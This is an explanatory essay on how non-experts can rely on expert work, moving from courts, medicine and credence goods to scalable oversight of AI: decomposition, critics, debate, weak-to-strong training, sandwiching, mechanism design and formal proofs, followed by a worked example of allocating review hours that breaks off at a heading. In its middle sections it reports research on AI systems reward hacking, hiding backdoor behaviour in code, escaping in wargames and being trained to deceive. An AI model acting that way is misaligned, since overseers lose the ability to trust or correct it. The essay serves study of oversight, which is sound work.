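Judges and juries have to decide between experts who disagree about subjects that neither judge nor jury has studied. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury should hear an expert at all. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested several questions for judges to consider:

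- Can anyone test the expert's theory, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it?
- How often does the method give wrong answers?
- Are there standards for carrying it out?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert evidence has stated explicitly that the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. These include sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied.

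Judges may struggle with these questions too. Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state judges and found that only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, or what an error rate is. Most still thought it was their job to screen experts.

English civil courts put more emphasis on the expert's loyalty. Experts owe a duty to the court that overrides their duty to whoever pays them. The court can also order the two sides' experts to meet and write down where they disagree and why, which may reduce a dispute over a 60-page report to two assumptions. In cross-examination, a lawyer, usually with help from another expert, can then expose weaknesses that a judge without scientific training can understand, such as an expert's admission that he never tested the sample.

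These protections can fail, as they did in the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, which is correct only if the deaths are independent. A shared genetic or environmental cause would make a second death much more likely. The figure was also not the chance that Clark was innocent, because double murders of babies are also extremely rare. Meadow's credentials were in medicine, and the jury heard from no statistician. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results.

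In 2025 a committee of the US federal courts proposed a rule that would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the same requirements as expert testimony. A judge could reasonably ask for an AI system's error rate on similar questions, and would often get a better answer than from a human expert. Cross-examination is harder to apply to AI, since a system may change a correct answer merely because someone challenges it. But AI researchers are testing a related method in which systems debate each other.

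### How a family doctor weighs a specialist's advice

Suppose a cardiologist recommends a new drug for a patient who also has kidney disease. The patient's family doctor may know far less about hearts but more about the patient. She can check whether the cardiologist saw the latest kidney results, whether the patient takes another drug that interacts with the new one, and whether the kidney specialist has given different advice. If the recommendation still seems odd, she can ask the cardiologist what would change his mind, or seek a second opinion.

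A professional who relies on an expert also needs to check that the expert answered the question asked. Lee, Pappius and Goldman (1983) studied 156 hospital consultations and found that in 14% of them, the requesting doctor and the consultant completely disagreed about both the reason for the consultation and the main clinical issue. Advice on the wrong problem can be hard to spot because everything in it may be true. An AI system that misreads its instructions causes the same difficulty, and a reviewer without technical knowledge can often detect the error by asking the system to restate the task.

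After the patient starts the drug, the family doctor can monitor his blood pressure and kidney function. If he gets worse, she has evidence against the advice even if she never understood the reasoning behind it.

### Services that buyers can't judge

Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether the work was good. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer can't assess at reasonable cost even after the purchase. Their example was an appendix operation, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Economists now call such services credence goods.

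In their 2006 survey of the theory, Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three ways a seller can cheat: provide more than the buyer needs, provide too little, or charge for work they never did. In their basic model, either verifiability or liability can keep the seller honest. Verifiability means the buyer can see which service the seller provided. Liability means the seller can't get away with a service that fails to solve the problem. The model also assumes that buyers are alike and that the same seller diagnoses and fixes the problem.

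Suppose a minor car repair costs a garage $100 and a major one costs $300. If the garage charges $150 and $450, it makes $50 on a minor repair and $150 on a major one, so it has a reason to recommend major repairs to everyone. If it charges $200 and $400, it makes $100 either way and gains nothing by lying. This works only if the customer can tell which repair the garage did, because otherwise the garage could do the minor repair and charge for the major one.

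Under liability, the garage could charge $350 for any repair. It would then choose the cheapest repair that works, since it would be liable if the repair failed.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested the theory in an experiment with 936 participants and found that liability made the market much more efficient, but verifiability had little effect. Competition lowered prices without making the market more efficient when sellers had no liability, and letting sellers build a reputation also did little. Professionals have more at stake than people in a laboratory, but they sometimes overtreat too. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% recommended treatment.

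An AI company that charges for computing time also earns more when its system does unnecessary work. Its logs may prove that an agent ran 400 tests on a piece of code, which satisfies verifiability, but a customer who can't judge the code won't know whether 40 would have been enough.

### What makes reliance reasonable

Professionals can reasonably rely on experts because of credentials, liability, independence, rival experts and eventual outcomes. AI systems have some equivalent of each, but not always a good one.

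An actuary's credentials are evidence of years of exams and supervised work, and a professional body can withdraw them. The nearest equivalents for AI are test results and outside evaluations. CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from five British and Irish accountancy bodies, lists third-party assessments of AI tools as a possible safeguard. Such an assessment can cover far more cases than an exam, but the results are harder to generalise from because AI systems' skills are uneven. The same unevenness weakens IESBA's advice to consider experience in a similar field when a field is new, if that advice is applied to AI.

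Liability gives experts a reason to be careful and their clients a chance of compensation. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), the UK Supreme Court removed expert witnesses' immunity from negligence claims by their own clients. Nobody can sue an AI system, so liability must fall on a person or a company. CCAB holds the accountant responsible for the outcome when an AI agent does the work. That protects the client, but the accountant may be unable to detect an error, and may not recover the loss from the developer because software contracts often cap damages. Making developers liable would put more of the pressure on those best able to improve the system, but a client would still have to discover the error and prove who caused it.

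An AI system that values a company's pensions may not be independent if its developer has a commercial relationship with that company. The larger problem is that whoever writes the system's instructions can influence its conclusions. CCAB lists pressure to use prompts that lead to a particular output as a threat to accountants' ethics. A company could also run the system repeatedly and submit only the result it likes. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a conveniently low estimate, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one. An auditor should therefore ask for a record of every run, or run the system herself with her own instructions.

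Rival experts help most when they have different information, methods or incentives. In court, the opposing side pays its expert to find mistakes, and that expert may have trained in a different tradition. A second AI system costs much less than a second actuary, so a reviewer could routinely consult five systems. But the systems' errors may be correlated, so five matching answers could be little better evidence than one. Disagreement is more useful, because a non-expert can use it to decide which part of the work to take to a human specialist.

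Outcomes that arrive soon enough can correct all the other supports. The last pension payment may be 60 years away, but an auditor can compare the number of deaths among pensioners each year with the number the actuary expected. If the actuary expected 100 deaths a year and only about 80 occur for several years in a row, he has probably underestimated how long people will live. AI systems can build up such a record quickly on tasks with early results.

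The manager may never learn from outcomes whether the hospital's encryption code is secure. Insecure code works as well as secure code until someone attacks it, and a thief who copies the records may leave no trace. She can pay security testers to attack the system before it holds real records. If they break in, she knows the system has a weakness without having to read the code, but if they fail, she knows only that these testers didn't find a way in during the time she paid for.

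## Judging AI work beyond the reviewer's expertise

A hospital manager who can't tell whether 200 lines of encryption code are secure can still see that two of them use the same number. If the published standard for that kind of encryption forbids using the number twice, she has found a serious flaw without understanding the rest of the code. Several methods of scalable oversight similarly turn a question the reviewer can't answer into smaller ones that she can.

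### Splitting the task into checkable parts

A person or an AI system can break a hard question into easier ones, and keep breaking those down until someone can check the answer to each. The system then combines the answers. In 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed training a model to imitate the combined answers, so that the improved model could help with harder questions.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers had a model summarise whole books in stages. It summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People could check each summary against the text it was made from without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones, but many read like lists of events. A summary can be faithful to every passage and still miss that the narrator is lying if the evidence is spread over many chapters.

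*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a 2025 experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, took splitting much further. The task was a puzzle that takes at least 1,048,575 moves to transfer 20 discs between pegs. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes. The researchers had a small model choose one move at a time, asking it repeatedly about each move until one answer was far enough ahead in votes, and it finished without an error. The experiment shows that small steps can be made very reliable. But because the researchers had given the model a strategy for the puzzle, the result is little evidence of whether a model can find a good way to split an unfamiliar task.

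The reviewer still has to judge whether correct parts would make a correct whole. The manager might get correct answers to 20 questions about the code and never learn that another question was needed.

Auditors split work in a similar way. Different people test a company's sales, inventory and pensions, and the partner draws a conclusion about the accounts as a whole. Double-entry bookkeeping helps them notice gaps because it records a sale on credit both as revenue and as a debt the customer owes. When an AI system draws up a list of questions, there is no second record to check it against, so reviewers can easily overlook a missing question.

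### AI critics

An AI critic reads another system's work and lists possible flaws, and the reviewer decides which are real. The critic does the searching, which takes expertise, and gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, such as "lines 40 and 120 use the same number."

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown AI-written criticisms. Two years later, OpenAI tested an AI critic for computer code. People working with it found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

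More recent work suggests that a critic should present evidence and leave the verdict to the reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check AI-written answers with an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate, but people who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only search results and evidence were better at deciding when to trust the assistant.

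False alarms are a bigger problem for a reviewer who can't assess the criticisms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of code are insecure, and a critic objects to 80% of the insecure ones and 20% of the others. It will flag 40 insecure pieces and 190 secure ones, so only 17% of its objections are justified. The manager could send all 230 to a cryptographer, which is much cheaper than sending 1,000, but the cryptographer wouldn't see the other ten insecure pieces.

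A solicitor who asks a colleague to find flaws in a draft gets the same kind of help. But the solicitor, unlike the hospital manager, usually knows enough to dismiss a bad objection.

### Debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments. A judge who may know much less than either model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.

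Chess shows why a debate between two experts might help the judge. An adviser who claims that a move wins by force would have to answer every possible reply to prove it alone, and with 30 replies at each of ten turns there are about 590 trillion lines of play. If a second expert disagrees, the two can play the game out, and the judge has to follow only one line. In theory, a judge with two perfect debaters can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes many questions about who wins a game. With only one perfect adviser, the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists think NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

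The judge still has to decide the narrow point on which the debate ends, and to trust that the losing side would have disputed a better point if there had been one.

In early experiments on debate, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge debates about stories they hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. A tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts they could rely on.

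In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which judges already had opinions. Judges were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single AI system that might be arguing for the wrong side. On COVID-19, people with mainstream views improved more than sceptics did. These results are encouraging evidence that debate helps human judges, although many people could have looked up the answers.

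*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) used debate during training. One model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge's verdict determines the reward. The debaters can reason privately beforehand, but one of the prompts limits each response to 150 words. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. No person judges the answers, so people need to test the AI judge on problems with known solutions.

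Debate between two models resembles cross-examination, but the two sides in a court case usually have different evidence and opposing interests. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake, and then neither will point it out. An argument can also be so long that the honest side can't find the faulty step, even if it can recognize that the argument is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that the second model estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the faulty one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes this work as an analysis of when such debates remain sound, so it doesn't guarantee soundness for every argument.

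### Training a strong model on weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples, getting some wrong, and the developer trains a stronger model on those labels. The developer hopes the stronger model can already recognize, say, insecure code fairly well, and needs the labels only to learn that this is the task. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern, the stronger model may not learn to repeat them.

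In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model as the supervisor. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model's potential the training recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the supervisor's, then training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

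Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a much better result on small open models. Human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods for five days and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. However, it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 in its own training system. The method may have suited the small models but not models in general.

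People still have to supply the labels, and their mistakes often follow a pattern. If the manager labels all long programs as secure, a strong model can learn that rule perfectly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that much of the gain came from differences between what the supervisor and the student knew, so a supervisor is less useful when it has the same gaps in knowledge as its student.

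Residents can become better doctors than the attendings who trained them. But a resident also sees how patients fare, reads research and learns from other attendings, while the student model in these experiments gets only one supervisor's labels.

### Testing the methods by sandwiching

To test such a method, researchers need to know the right answers while the participants do not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested choosing a task that an AI system does better than non-experts but that experts can still judge. The non-experts use the method with the system, and the experts score the result. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

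Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, with exam questions and questions about long texts that participants had little time to read. Participants chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone.

A sandwiching experiment on the encryption problem could ask hospital managers to judge 100 pieces of code, half of them with flaws that cryptographers had planted. The experiment needs to compare the managers' accuracy after watching a debate with the accuracy of the AI system's own verdict, as well as with the managers' accuracy alone. Suppose the managers judge 50% of the pieces correctly alone and 78% after the debate, while the AI system's verdict is right 80% of the time. The debate would have helped the managers, but they would have done better to accept the AI system's verdict.

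Results for one method may also reveal little about another. According to a 2025 project listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods. The project proposes comparing methods by how much better an AI system scores when arguing for the truth than for something false. If the system scores equally well either way, the method gives it no reason to be honest.

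Researchers can't use sandwiching where there are no experts to score the work, but they can measure how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and system grows, and extrapolate.

### What happens as the skill gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* used ratings like those of chess players to measure that change. Each AI model had a general rating, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it oversaw others and how well it resisted oversight. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time:

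1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11.

The researchers had models play four games. They expected oversight skill to stay flat in models too weak to understand a game, rise with general ability, and level off once a model had mastered the game. From the fitted ratings, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
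|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate seems by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

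These figures assume help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Shorter steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. If each of three steps works 90% of the time, all three work only 73% of the time. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success, and the estimates still fell as the gap widened.

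In debates, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge. In the code game, greater ability helped the author of the hidden behaviour more, mainly because stronger models more often produced programs that worked. When the hidden behaviour did work, it was no harder to catch in programs by stronger models.

The low numbers are a reason not to rely on oversight alone, but they aren't forecasts for today's systems. The models are now old, the overseers were all AI systems, and the opponents were instructed to misbehave. Some of the games were also much simpler than real work.

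### Oversight as contract design

Economists have long studied how to get good work from people whose aims and abilities an employer can't see. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems. In one of its models, a person decides how much power to give a weak monitor that oversees a stronger system.

For example, suppose a legal claim should settle for some fraction of its full value, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely to be right. The strong system can work out the right fraction but may prefer one that is 0.3 higher. The monitor can't work it out but can tell whether the system is biased, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor also prefers settlements that are 0.1 too high. The table shows the average squared error under three arrangements.

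| The monitor's power | Unbiased system | System biased by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system's choice, or use 0.5 instead | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range the system may choose from | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can set rewards replaces the system's bias with the monitor's own, so every settlement is 0.1 too high. This improves the outcome if the system is biased but worsens it otherwise. With these numbers, simple approval is best when the chance of bias is below about 9%, limits are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%. Under simple approval, the monitor lets the biased system go ahead, although the person would do slightly better with a fixed settlement of 0.5.

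Law firms make similar choices when they decide whether a supervisor should approve settlements, cap them or set bonuses. A partner can also talk to a supervisor whose judgement seems off, whereas in the model the outcome depends only on the arrangement.

Bergemann and colleagues also find an arrangement that gives the right settlement every time, even if the person knows only the maximum size of the monitor's bias. The person offers the monitor a fixed menu of rewards. If the monitor misstates the system's bias, the rewards sometimes lead the system to choose an absurd settlement, such as 1.8 times the value of the claim. That outcome is also bad for the monitor, so it reports the bias accurately.

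This requires a monitor that measures the bias exactly. If an honest monitor underestimated the bias by 0.05, the system would choose the absurd settlement in 5% of cases, and the average squared error would be about 0.036, compared with about 0.023 if the same monitor were free to set any rewards. The result shows that a biased monitor can still be valuable, but copying it directly would be risky.

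The economists' model of peer scoring shows how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Imagine two AI reviewers of a program that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, neither notices a problem. If it is flawed, exactly one of them does. A reviewer who has seen no problem should therefore think there is a two-thirds chance that the other hasn't either, and one who has seen a problem can be sure that the other hasn't. Each reviewer's score depends on both reports:

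| The reviewer reports | The other reports no problem | The other reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| A problem | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who saw no problem scores 5/9 on average for saying so and 3/9 for inventing one. A reviewer who saw a problem scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honest reporting scores higher in both cases, even though nobody ever finds out whether the program was sound.

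But the reviewers could also settle into one always reporting a problem and the other never doing so. Neither would gain by changing, and the reports would be worthless. The person designing the scores must also know what each reviewer believes about the other. Qiu and colleagues (2026), whose work Bergemann and colleagues describe, used a weaker expert model to estimate how one answer predicts another. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive.

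### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check a proof written in a formal language, one logical step at a time, so the reviewer doesn't need expertise in the argument. The program applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, and it checks the end of a very long proof as reliably as the beginning.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The published proof ran to 129 pages. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. They produced 13 million lines of code in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s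 Last Theorem in Lean*, people suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

The project is also the most impressive example of splitting a task. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after moving to a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that links mathematical statements in a tree, so that people and AI agents can work on them in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Before starting on a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. Lean then checked that each part was right and that the parts together proved the theorem. The people who judged summaries of single passages had no such check on the whole book.

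People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If it allowed n to be 2, the theorem would be false, because 3² + 4² = 5². A statement that is too narrow is more dangerous. If it covered only even values of n, Lean could accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person can check one line and the definitions it uses. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the line matched the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean.

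Reviewers must also check what the proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made a nonsensical proof appear to pass. The false proof relied on an extra assumption, which reviewers could find by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, and two separate checkers also accepted it.

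The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, written in 24 days by dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, so they used a different route for that part.

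According to the theorem, every such group belongs to one of several families or is one of 26 exceptions. Its meaning therefore depends on the definitions of those families and exceptions, which take much more work to check than Fermat's one line. If a definition were loose enough to include every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gave a formal statement of the classification years before anyone had a formal proof, and defined most of the exceptions explicitly. A mathematician could compare definitions like these with the textbooks without reading any of the 43 million lines.

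In a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion, Auguste Poiroux said that he and his colleagues had manually checked the critical statements in an earlier formal proof.

An accountant who confirms that the books balance does something similar, since balanced books can still record a sale that never happened. But the accountant has to look outside the books to check that the sale took place, while a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant.

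Programmers can use the same method on code. Firefox has included formally verified encryption code since 2017, so the hospital manager could require an AI system to supply a proof that its code meets a published specification. She would still need an expert to read the specification, which may be far shorter than the proof. The proof would not cover anything the specification left out, such as a nurse writing the password on a sticky note.

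### When only the outcome can settle it

No program can check whether a client should accept £200,000 to settle a claim, because the answer depends partly on how a judge will react to a nervous witness and how much the client would mind losing. Nobody knows how to state those factors formally, and business strategy has the same problem. A program can still check the arithmetic and the deadlines, and someone can look up the cases.

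Perhaps nobody needs to check an AI system's reasoning if the results are good. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A randomised trial can show that a drug designed by an AI system works even if no chemist understands the design. If an AI system's legal advice reliably made clients better off, it would seem odd to reject the advice because a lawyer couldn't follow its reasoning.

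That is a strong argument for tasks with quick, frequent and measurable results. Suppose good advice wins 60% of cases and mediocre advice wins 50%. A firm would need the results of about 150 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. A service that recovers small debts might have that many within a week, but a firm with ten comparable cases a year would wait 15 years, by which time the AI system would have changed many times.

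Outcomes may also not show what would have happened otherwise. A client who settles for £200,000 never learns what the court would have awarded. If the firm has many similar claims, it could compare the results of clients who received AI advice with those of clients who didn't, ideally after assigning clients to the two groups at random, but it can't make that comparison for a one-off merger.

Before a firm relies on a system's strategy, it can ask the system to predict events over the next few months, such as whether the other side will make a new offer, and then score the predictions. If the system predicts badly, it is a poor guide to the case. Accurate predictions justify some trust, but they are weaker evidence about a judgment two years away.

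The measure may also leave out something important. Cutting maintenance can raise a factory's profits for years before a machine fails. A system trained on yearly profits would learn to recommend the cuts, and the results would appear to confirm its advice until the failure. The owner would need an engineer to inspect the machines before then.

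## A worked example of dividing limited review time

Suppose an office receives 10,000 AI-drafted documents a month and its reviewers have 400 hours to check them. All figures in this example are invented. The office has sorted the documents into three tiers by how much harm an error would do, counting an error in a routine letter as 1 unit of harm. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the documents they read.

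| Tier | Documents | Share with an error | Harm per error | Minutes to review | Total harm if nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 4% | 100 | 60 | 800 |
| Medium | 1,800 | 3% | 10 | 20 | 540 |
| Low | 8,000 | 2% | 1 | 5 | 160 |

Reading everything would take 1,467 hours, so most documents have to go out unread.

### Harm averted per hour

An hour of review in the high tier covers one document and prevents, on average, 0.04 × 100 × 0.8 = 3.2 units of harm. An hour in the medium tier covers three documents and prevents 0.72 units, and an hour in the low tier covers twelve and prevents 0.19.

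The office therefore reads all 200 high-risk documents, which takes half its time. It spends 25 hours on a random sample of 300 low-risk documents and the remaining 175 hours on 525 medium-risk ones. The alternative in the table is to spread the same hours evenly, so that reviewers read about 27% of every tier. (Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Tier | Documents read, graded plan | Harm averted | Documents read, even plan | Harm averted |
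|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 640 | 55 | 175 |
| Medium | 525 | 126 | 491 | 118 |
| Low | 300 | 5 | 2,182 | 35 |
| Total | 1,025 | 771 | 2,727 | 327 |

The graded plan averts more than twice as much harm, and reviewers read fewer than half as many documents. The office can get this benefit with rough estimates of harm, because it should still spend its first hours on the high tier even if an error there did 25 units of harm instead of 100.

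There is some evidence for allocating checks this way. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Because OSHA had chosen some of its inspections at random, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, could estimate the effect of an inspection: 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. They calculated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. OSHA tends to go by past injury records, but a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is among the most dangerous today, as the three write in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review). These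 are calculations from past data, and OSHA has not tested the new targeting in a trial.

### Which medium-risk documents to read, and how fast

The figure of 126 units for the medium tier is based on reviewers picking the 525 documents at random. They could do better by choosing which documents to review, but the riskiest ones may not be the best choice. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers to review from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. One ranked answers by the risk of error alone. The other also considered how much harm the error would do and how easily someone could correct it from the evidence. Both selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the first selected about 43 correctable ones and the second about 102.

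The second method also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to correct. An office can hold back a document it can't fix, though the study did not count this as a success. So the office should give some weight to how easily it can fix an error, but less than the study did. It should also choose some of the 525 at random so that it can still estimate the tier's error rate.

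Another option is to skim all 1,800 medium-risk documents in the same 175 hours, at just under six minutes each. This would avert more harm if reviewers caught more than 23% of the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each minute yields less than the one before. In that model, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in 20 minutes catches about 37% in six, so skimming averts more harm. But if the reviewer spends the first five minutes opening the file and reading the instructions, skimming catches only about 9% of errors and averts much less harm than the first option.

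Having less time does affect patent examiners' decisions. Wasserman, in answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that each promotion at the US patent office cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10–15%. Frakes and Wasserman found in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* that examiners scrutinised applications less after these promotions and granted more of them. The office could plant errors in its documents and compare how many of them reviewers find at each speed.

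### A sample that averts almost nothing

The low-tier sample averts about 5 units of harm a month, while the same 25 hours would avert 18 in the medium tier. The office gives up those 13 or so units to test its assumption that only 2% of low-risk documents contain an error. Low-risk documents make up four-fifths of everything it sends out.

If the assumption is right, reviewers should find about five errors in the 300 documents, and would find ten or more in only about 2% of months. If the true error rate were 4%, they would find ten or more about half the time. They would almost always find that many if the rate were 7.5%, the point at which an hour of review averts as much harm in the low tier as in the medium tier. The sample is therefore large enough to detect a change that should alter the plan.

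In a public comment on the US rules for cervical smear laboratories, Gill (2012) advises dividing the number of errors found on rescreening by the rescreeners' catch rate. Ten errors in the sample would then mean about 12.5 actual errors, or an error rate of just over 4%. Gill also warns that a record with no errors can be misleading, and cites a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 smears and reported no errors for 33 of its 65 screeners.

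### When the work is beyond the reviewers

Suppose the high-risk documents turn out to be too technical for the reviewers, who catch only 20% of the errors in them. The harm averted in that tier falls from 640 units to 160, and the total falls from 771 to about 291, which is less than the even plan was expected to avert.

Moving the hours elsewhere doesn't help. Even at a 20% catch rate, an hour of review in the high tier averts 0.8 units, slightly more than in the medium tier. If the office stopped reviewing the high tier and spent those 200 hours on the medium tier, it would avert about 275 units in all.

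The office might also mistake the failure for an improvement in the AI system, because its reviewers would find one or two serious errors a month instead of six or seven. Omissions are especially easy to miss. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can check a false citation in an AI-written draft against a database, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research.

Using several AI reviewers might raise the catch rate. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which these reviewers would struggle to recognise.

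Restoring the catch rate to 80% would avert another 480 units. Reading every remaining medium-risk document would avert only 306 and take 425 more hours. The office should therefore look for a specialist before it hires more general reviewers.

### Documents in the wrong tier

Now suppose that 100 of the 8,000 low-risk documents belong in the high tier, perhaps because they looked like routine letters but set court deadlines. At a 4% error rate, they contain four errors that would do 400 units of harm, but the plan assigns those errors almost no harm.

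The random sample has only about a 14% chance of including any of the four documents with errors, but a 98% chance of including at least one of the 100 misplaced letters. Reviewers should therefore check whether each sampled document is in the right tier as well as whether it is correct. If they find one misplaced letter, they have enough reason to search for others like it.

Once the office finds all 100, reviewing them properly takes 100 hours and averts 320 units. Those hours would have averted 72 units in the medium tier, so moving them averts 248 more units overall without hiring anyone.

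### A model update

Suppose the developer then replaces the model. The new version makes errors in 0.5% of low-risk documents, down from 2%, but in 9% of medium-risk ones, up from 3%. The total number of errors falls from 222 to 210, so the developer can truthfully advertise an improvement. But the harm from leaving every document unreviewed rises from 1,500 units to 2,460.

The same review plan now averts 1,019 units of harm instead of 771, because there are more errors to catch. But the harm that gets past review has almost doubled, from 729 units to 1,441. A manager who looked only at harm averted would miss this and think review had improved.

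If the office picks its medium-risk documents at random, it should notice the change quickly, since reviewers would find about 38 errors a month instead of 13. But reviewers may check less carefully because of the old version's record. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up nine figures in each financial brief. Another model had drafted the briefs, and 30% of them contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

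The experiment used 40 drafts and a single AI reviewer, so human reviewers might behave differently. Still, after an update, the office should stop giving reviewers the old error rates until it has checked a random sample from every tier.

### More reviewers or less work

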